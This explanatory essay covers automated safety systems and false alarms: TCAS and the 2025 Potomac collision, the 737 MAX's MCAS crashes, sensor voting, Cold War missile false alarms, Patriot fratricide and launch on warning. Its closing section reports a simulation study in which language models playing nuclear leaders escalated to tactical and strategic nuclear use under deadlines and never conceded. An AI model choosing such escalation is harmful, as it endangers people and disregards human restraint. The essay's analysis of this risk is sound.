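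On 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS gave a "Traffic, traffic" warning 19 seconds before the collision. It did not then command the pilots to climb or descend, because the jet was below 900 feet, where TCAS does not issue those commands.

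PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a warning alone. The jet's pilots were also turning towards a short runway at night, and the warning didn't include the helicopter's position. When PSA crews flew the same approach in a simulator and received the warning, one captain saw that the aircraft was too high and chose to abandon the landing. Both members of that crew later rated their workload as intolerable. The NTSB thinks it unlikely that the jet's pilots made a focused search for the helicopter.

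PSA also trained its crews to obey TCAS commands promptly, even against a controller's instructions. The NTSB therefore thinks the pilots would probably have obeyed a command if they had received one, which might have prevented the collision. It concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its alerting criteria and low-altitude limits.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different devices and limits. They measured the risk of a near miss, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, because they could not measure collisions directly.

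| Change | Fall in the risk of a near miss |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with commands allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, the unfinished helicopter version, on the Black Hawk, with no change to the jet's limits | More than 50% |

With its present limits, ACAS Xa would not have issued a command either, although its warning would have come about eight seconds earlier. The limits mattered more than the device because they blocked the command that its better prediction would have produced.

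The simulations assumed that pilots obeyed every command after five seconds, which is optimistic for a crew that busy. They also covered only this encounter, in which the danger was real, so they can't show how many needless commands a lower limit would produce. The number might be large around this airport, where airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. At 400 feet, a false command to climb would make a crew abandon a landing, and some of those crews would be flying towards other traffic. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether it could safely lower the limits, and to require the change only if it could.

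The blocked command was the last chance to prevent the collision, but the conditions that led to it had existed for years. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach path and for failing to review such routes and act on earlier warnings. Pilots and controllers had reported more than one close call a month near the airport in the four years before the accident, and nobody had to assess those reports within seconds.

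An earlier warning might also have helped. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position (ADS-B Out), but they don't have to carry the equipment that receives these broadcasts (ADS-B In). In the NTSB's simulation, an ADS-B In display would have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, each time giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The first alert would have given them 40 seconds more warning than they had, leaving time to look for the helicopter and break off the approach if they couldn't find it.

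The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require ADS-B In. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on all aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Congress has not yet passed the requirement, and negotiators are still working on the rules for military aircraft.

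## The Boeing 737 MAX and one faulty sensor

TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend but leaves them in control of the plane. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had a system that moved a control surface by itself. In two crashes less than five months apart, it repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The crashes killed 346 people.

### What the system was for

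The MAX has larger engines than the previous version of the 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In its review, the FAA (2020) explains that this makes the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as when the aircraft is close to a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. US rules require that the pilot have to pull harder on the column as that angle, called the *angle of attack*, increases.

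Boeing met the rule with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a limit, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down and made the pilot pull harder. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older version that pilots would not need simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety agency's final report on the first crash.

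The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers. Each computer took its reading from the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. MCAS therefore relied on one sensor per flight and never compared its reading with the other's.

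MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but releasing those switches also reset the system. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer down again. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back into balance. If they trimmed it only partway, the next command added to the remaining imbalance.

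The five-second wait was hesitation without deliberation, since the software did nothing with it except read the same sensor again.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair. The installation test should have caught the error, since a deliberately misaligned sensor failed the same test when the NTSB and Boeing later tried it. The engineer had not recorded the test values, and the photographs supplied as proof showed a different aircraft.

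That night another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, as it does to warn of an approaching stall, and MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times. After about three minutes and 40 seconds, the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor and flew on safely. Their report to the engineers mentioned neither the shaking nor the switches.

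Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The flight recorder shows that the two sensors' readings were 21 degrees apart from the takeoff run until the end of the flight. The captain's control column began to shake as the nose wheel left the runway, and messages warned that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed. The answers could not show which display was right, because the controller's screen showed the altitude the aircraft was transmitting and its speed over the ground rather than its airspeed.

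When the flaps were fully retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, though their manuals did not mention the system. They retracted the flaps about two and a half minutes later. MCAS then activated 26 more times in six and a half minutes, about once every 15 seconds, according to KNKT's log.

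The captain countered the nose-down commands with the trim switches, but MCAS usually started again five seconds after he let go. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches move the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so he had to hold them for longer. By the time he handed over control, he had trimmed the nose up for about two minutes, against roughly a minute and a half of nose-down commands. This kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he never finished.

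The captain then asked the first officer to take over without saying how much he had been trimming. The table gives the trim in cockpit units, where 0 is fully nose-down. The captain had kept control by holding the trim above about 5.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Command | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 46 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
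| 39 | MCAS, down for 3 seconds, then first officer, up for 1 | 2.9 |
| 35 | First officer, up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 18 | First officer, up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 11 | MCAS, down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending. MCAS had just started another command when the recording stopped.

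MCAS did not check its sensor reading against the other evidence available. The sensor on the right gave a usable reading throughout, and comparing the two would have taken a fraction of a second. The other instruments showed a fairly level aircraft flying fast, which does not fit a stall. Each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, his correction was another sign that something was wrong, but the software used it only as a signal to start again. It treated one reading as certain, which Cromwell's rule forbids.

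Neither pilot could see that the sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message, but its software displayed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, concluded that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

The crew could have kept control by cutting the power to the motor, as the previous crew did, or by trimming fully back into balance after each activation. They could also have left the trim switches alone and held the nose up with the column. MCAS repeated its command only after a pilot had used the switches, so a series of partial corrections was more dangerous than none.

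### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included using the cutout switches. The agency had concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work it out, based on the one crew that flew to Jakarta and needed 12 activations to do so. The FAA treated the order as a stopgap while Boeing revised the software, and the MAX kept flying.

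On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). All 157 people on board died. The crew had reported a "flight control problem" shortly before losing contact, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

Ethiopia's preliminary report, published the following month, included the flight recorder data. Soon after takeoff the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. MCAS commanded the nose down four times. After the second command the crew cut the power with the cutout switches, so the third had no effect. They then tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, but the aircraft's speed made it very hard to move and they could not. About two and a half minutes after cutting the power they evidently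 restored it, and they briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later MCAS made its fourth command, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

Ethiopia's final report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In December 2022, the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because the Ethiopian report left them out (NTSB, 2022). It then objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). Some people involved in the inquiry thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

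Even if they are right, the crew found the cutout switches within about 40 seconds, far sooner than the crew on the flight to Jakarta, but they still crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes.

### Why one sensor seemed enough

Aircraft designers grade each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the designers must analyse it. Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. KNKT explains that a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas a hazardous one must be a hundred times rarer. The major grade also meant Boeing did not have to trace in detail what a single faulty part could cause.

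Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the nose dropping and the trim wheel turning. Following FAA guidance, it assumed they would react within three seconds. They would pull on the column, trim the aircraft back and, if the problem continued, use the cutout switches, as 737 pilots had long learned to do from memory. False readings were also rare. Boeing counted 25 false or unexplained stall warnings, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on the 737.

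That rate is about one in ten million flight hours, which would nearly meet the standard even for a hazardous failure. KNKT calculated a rate ten times higher from the MAX's own record, but that figure is based on a single failure in a young fleet. A low failure rate was not enough anyway, because an airliner must be able to survive any single failure. Boeing's safety case therefore depended on how well pilots would cope with a sensor failure.

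Boeing tested an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, the maximum in the original design. They did not reproduce a false sensor reading or the shaking control column and conflicting displays that come with it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each.

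After flight tests showed that MCAS needed more force at low speed, Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement there from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which made the pilot's reaction time far more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, a 0.6-degree movement takes 2.2 seconds and would end before a pilot with a three-second reaction time did anything. A 2.5-degree movement takes 9.3 seconds. A pilot who stops it after three seconds has to undo 0.8 degrees, while one who takes nine seconds has to undo three times as much.

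Two uncorrected activations would now push the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. Boeing reviewed its hazard assessment after the change but did not update the stabilizer's safety document. It told the FAA's flight test staff about the larger movement, but KNKT thinks the agency's flight control specialists may not have known.

The Lion Air captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, much as Boeing had assumed. But he took ten seconds to use the trim switches during the first activation and eight during the next. KNKT argues that the fault was hard to recognise. A typical runaway stabilizer moves continuously, but MCAS kept stopping and starting. On older 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down trim, but on the MAX Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was active.

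Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals because it expected the system to work in the background, where crews would rarely encounter it. The FAA accepted this, although the discussions did not cover a failure like the one on Flight 610.

KNKT also found fault with the crew, the airline and others on the ground. The captain and first officer each concentrated on their own task and did not share what they knew. The first officer's training records showed repeated difficulty handling the aircraft. The pilots never declared an emergency, and the controller gave them eight heading changes after they had reported a flight control problem. If the previous crew had reported the shaking control column, or if the engineer had done the installation test properly, the aircraft might not have taken off. These failures matter, but they each became dangerous only because MCAS could act on one bad reading.

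### What the redesign gave up

The new software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time. Boeing chose this margin to allow for the sensors' tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The readings were 21 degrees apart on the Lion Air flight and about 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would have disabled MCAS both times.

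If the two readings are close enough, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result. For example, if the previous result is 3 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, the new result is 4. The result can rise only when both readings are above it, and then no further than the lower one, so MCAS cannot start unless both sensors show a high angle. The FAA notes that this also limits the effect of a sensor whose reading swings up and down.

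MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises past the limit, and it can't activate again until the angle has fallen well below it. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that a pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. Boeing says the changes will prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash from recurring. The FAA added revised checklists, simulator training and a working disagreement message on every MAX. Its new standard was that safety after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system should not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, which abandons the idea behind the three-second assumption.

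A single faulty sensor now disables MCAS, along with a related system that helps the aircraft hold its speed. If the pilot then gets close to a stall, the column feels lighter than the rules require when everything is working. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains why the FAA accepted this drawback. A pilot should never get that close to a stall in normal flight, and one who does can still lower the nose by pushing on the column. The FAA compares the case to a twin-engine aircraft, which must meet every rule with both engines running but only has to fly on and land safely with one. A warning light tells the crew that MCAS is off, and the aircraft may not take off again until engineers have repaired the system.

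The exception is when a sensor's electrical circuit fails. The computers can then identify the invalid reading, and MCAS continues on the remaining sensor alone. A bird could later break that sensor too, but the FAA considers this combination extremely improbable. It also tested the single activation that would result and found that pilots could control it.

The FAA had an independent board of experts review the redesign. The European Union's regulator, EASA, made its own assessment and widened it from MCAS to the whole flight control system, according to its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

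### Two sensors or three

Families of the Ethiopian victims and the British Airline Pilots Association were among those who asked the FAA to require at least three angle-of-attack readings. When two sensors disagree, software cannot determine which is wrong, but a third reading lets it discard the outlier and keep MCAS running. The FAA replied that the extra reading was unnecessary because the aircraft was safe without MCAS.

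Nuclear power stations commonly use three or more channels to shut down a reactor. In a two-out-of-three system, three separate channels measure a quantity such as pressure, and the reactor shuts down, or "trips", when any two of them signal that it should. A false trip interrupts electricity generation and puts some strain on the plant, while a missed trip could damage the core.

Let q be the probability that one sensor signals a trip when there is no danger. If the three sensors err independently, the probability of a false trip is 3q²(1 − q) for exactly two errors plus q³ for three, which equals 3q² − 2q³. The same formula gives the probability of a missed trip if q is the probability that one sensor misses a real danger. The table assumes that each sensor signals a false trip 1% of the time and misses a real danger 2% of the time.

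| Arrangement | False trip when there is no danger | Missed trip when there is danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Three sensors, any two can trip | 0.03% | 0.12% |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote reduce both, with about one thirty-fourth as many false trips and one seventeenth as many misses as a single sensor. A reactor needs this arrangement because it has to avoid both errors, and because the plant still has two working channels if one fails.

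The redesigned MCAS resembles the arrangement in which both sensors must agree, which has the fewest false activations and the most misses. This suits MCAS because its false activations brought down two airliners, while its absence makes the control column feel too light. If a false activation counts as a loss of 100 and a missed one as a loss of 1, the system should activate only when the probability that it is needed exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. One sensor could hardly justify that much confidence, particularly for an angle that the aircraft should never reach in normal flight.

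The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and that assumption matters more as sensors are added. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a common cause, such as icing or a workshop's faulty calibration, makes all three read high together. The rate of false trips then rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%, and adding more sensors of the same kind would barely reduce it. Some people who wrote to the FAA suggested calculating the third angle of attack from other instruments, since every vane on the nose is exposed to the same weather and birds.

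## Missile warnings and the time to doubt them

When several sensors measure the same thing at the same moment, a system can reject a faulty reading that disagrees with the majority. But an officer watching for nuclear missiles may have to judge an alarm before a second kind of sensor can confirm or contradict it. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes later.

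### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker outside Moscow that monitored Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellites. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, one of the nine satellites signaled that a missile had left Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then signaled four more launches. Petrov later told the BBC that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command.

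Stanislav Petrov judged the missile warning false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But WGBH (2017) reports that he insisted until the end of his life that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic.

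The radars showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm at first, because real missiles would not yet have come into view. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence. The four later reports should not have made the first more believable, since all five came from the same satellite. The usual explanation is that it registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust, and such a reflection can set off several reports in a row.

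Petrov didn't know he was right. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, he could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would already have landed. Accounts differ on whether he had five or ten minutes to decide, and on what he did. In some, he kept the warning from his superiors, but he could not have hidden the alerts because they went to the General Staff automatically. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

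There are good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a satellite alarm, as the popular claim that Stanislav Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war assumes. Soviet planners had mainly prepared their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, the General Staff's strongest response would have been a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate, and no missile would have been launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

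Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear alert practices, argued that launching on warning became central to the Soviet posture as warning systems improved. The National Security Archive (2019) reports his argument but says that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented. So nobody can say what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, though several people would still have had the chance to stop a Soviet launch.

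Those people were tense. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman that the National Security Archive (2018) published. Other documents in the collection show that in 1983 senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees.

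### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would not have helped the Americans on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the apparent attack had all the signs of an attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and missiles.

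The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of a false missile warning from the memoir of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. William Odom, a military aide, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that 250 missiles had been launched. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

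Software that simulated an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles launched as 000. On 3 June 1980, some of the zeros changed to twos, and the messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, but commanders went no further because satellites and radars showed no missiles. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

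Almost the same message appeared three days later, while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault. The duty officers kept it from triggering as high-level a conference call as the first one had, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Checking was harder when a sensor rather than a computer raised the alarm. On 3 October 1979 a radar warning system reported a submarine missile off Oregon. Odom wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). One March evening during Carter's presidency, the Soviet Union did launch two missiles, and the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officials waited five minutes and saw both land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east,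 according to a memo in the National Security Archive.

Brown told Carter that another malfunction might well produce another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable act. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thought this too optimistic. He argued that if one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. He also thought that blaming a chip or a tape let officials avoid asking why the command system allowed such errors to spread.

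### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once every ten years, a real attack occurs once every thousand years, and the system detects every real attack. In a thousand years it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true alarm, so the probability that any given alarm is real is about 1%.

The system in this example is very accurate by ordinary standards, with an error on only one day in about 3,650. But days without an attack are so common that even a tiny error rate on those days produces far more false alarms than real ones. A high confidence reading helps only if false alarms tend to come with lower readings, and the false alarm Petrov saw came with a high one.

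A second, independent sensor changes the odds much more. If the radars would confirm 99% of real attacks but only one in a thousand false alarms, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.001 = 990, from 1 in 100 to 9.9 to 1, which makes the attack about 91% likely to be real. If the radars show nothing when they should have detected an attack, the probability drops to about one in 10,000. The first alarm therefore justifies checking the radars, but hardly justifies doing anything that can't be undone.

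The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. But five false alarms occurred between October 1979 and early June 1980, and less serious ones are much more frequent.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. For an acute crisis, the table assumes a 1% chance of attack within two weeks, equivalent to a rate of 0.26 a year.

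| Situation | Real attacks per year | False alarms per year | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Tense year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Acute crisis | 0.26 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Acute crisis with ten times as many false alarms | 0.26 | 1 | 21% |

The last row matters because a crisis can also produce more false alarms. Forces move, exercises look like preparations for an attack, and officers assume the worst about unclear signals. A leader who raises the estimated chance of an attack but not of a false alarm will be much too sure that an attack is under way. The figures for a crisis also depend heavily on how likely the people in charge think an attack is, and in 1983 some of them had spent two years looking for signs of one.

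### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews had much less time than Brzezinski had, and a much better reason to fire. Their main job was to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

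At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The battery queried the aircraft using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew.

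The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the inquiry accepted that they had followed the rules for self-defence. It also found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry found several other causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

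In early April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

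Two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But there were only nine real missiles, so two of these eleven engagements, nearly one in five, hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriot had still made only two errors, the share would have been about one in 450. The 2003 error rate per flight might have been tolerable in the war the Patriot's designers had prepared for.

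### The case for automatic fire

The board said the automatic design "would be needed for heavy missile attacks" and did not conclude that automatic fire was wrong in principle. Suppose ten ballistic missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. If a person must approve every shot, the operator can check only four, and the other six land.

The board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements with enemy missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. The board recommended more operator control because it expected future batteries to face missiles and friendly aircraft at the same time.

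A ballistic missile follows a path that few aircraft can imitate, so a system usually has good reason to classify it quickly. An aircraft descending to land, however, can look like an anti-radiation missile for a few seconds. It is probably better to let the system fire at once on ballistic tracks well separated from any aircraft's, and to make it wait, even for 20 seconds, on tracks that a friendly aircraft could produce. But ballistic classifications need testing too, since the software in the F/A-18 case classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile.

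Mistaken attacks can still happen when a person, rather than a machine, decides to fire. On 2 March 2026, early in the US war with Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, while NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired by mistake. All three crews survived. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar never detected the drone, which struck about 20 minutes after loudspeakers had announced an "all clear". A system that fired faster would not have helped those soldiers, because there was no alarm to act on.

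### Launching on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States has had the option since the late 1970s. Its satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles from Russia, and its silo-based Minuteman missiles need about seven minutes to reach high altitude after the president decides to launch. Assessment and communication also take time, so the president may have only a few minutes to choose.

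Defenders of launching on warning mostly argue that it prevents attacks. In 1970 Harold Brown, then an arms control negotiator, wrote that the possibility of a prompt launch would make a Soviet strike on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the warheads might hit empty silos. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several presidents, also saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence. Under President Reagan's more careful 1981 directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do.

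That directive separates deterrence, which depends on what the enemy believes, from the danger of an accidental war, which depends on what the president would really do. The argument often treats the two as one. In theory a country can have deterrence without that danger. In practice, crews have to train for a prompt launch and missiles have to stay ready for one. Blair recalled practising such a launch a hundred times between 1972 and 1974.

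Odom attacked launching on warning from inside the White House in the autumn of 1979. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that American missiles would be aimed at silos the Soviets had already emptied. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, reportedly said that the country would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minutemen to be sure that enough survived. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, as president, expressed concern about it, but neither changed the posture.

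The action threshold makes Nitze's point clearer. A launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, while holding back during a real attack loses the land-based missiles but leaves the submarines able to retaliate. If the first loss is a hundred times the second, the president should launch only when the probability of attack is above 99%. In the example above, satellite and radar warnings together give a probability of only 91% in ordinary times, but more than 99.9% in the acute crisis. Launching on warning is therefore most likely to look justified in a crisis, when the estimate behind it is mostly a guess by frightened people.

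The calculation also assumes that the two signals fail independently. In November 1979, a single piece of test software fed the displays at three headquarters, so the agreement between those screens added no evidence of an attack.

McNamara tried to make waiting safer rather than speed up the decision. Because submarines at sea and missiles in hardened silos can survive an attack, a president can wait to be sure a warning is real and still be able to retaliate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders semi-automatically if nuclear weapons were exploding and it had lost contact with the leadership. Perimeter also reduced the need to act on a warning, though it left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Blair was uneasy about so much automation.

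### AI in nuclear decisions

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks by processing far more sensor data in the time available. As a reason for caution, it describes a Soviet system whose output was biased because it received only selected data that tended to confirm what its users already thought about American aggression.

By the base-rate calculation, if AI cut false alarms tenfold, to one in a hundred years, still only 9% of alarms in ordinary times would be real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the rate would have to fall to one false alarm in a thousand years, which nobody could confirm by watching the system for a decade or two. Engineers also have no real attacks to train the system on.

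In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing actions from a ladder that ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline.

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, and its share of wins rose from none to 75%. Two of its deadline games ended in full strategic war, which it hadn't chosen. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, and in these games it replaced moves that were already extreme. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions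 available, even when it was losing.

There were few games, and Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the scenario may account for some of the change. The models were also trying to win a contest and had no warning display to doubt. Even so, a deadline that makes defeat final puts the same pressure on a player as missiles that will be destroyed in their silos unless they are launched.

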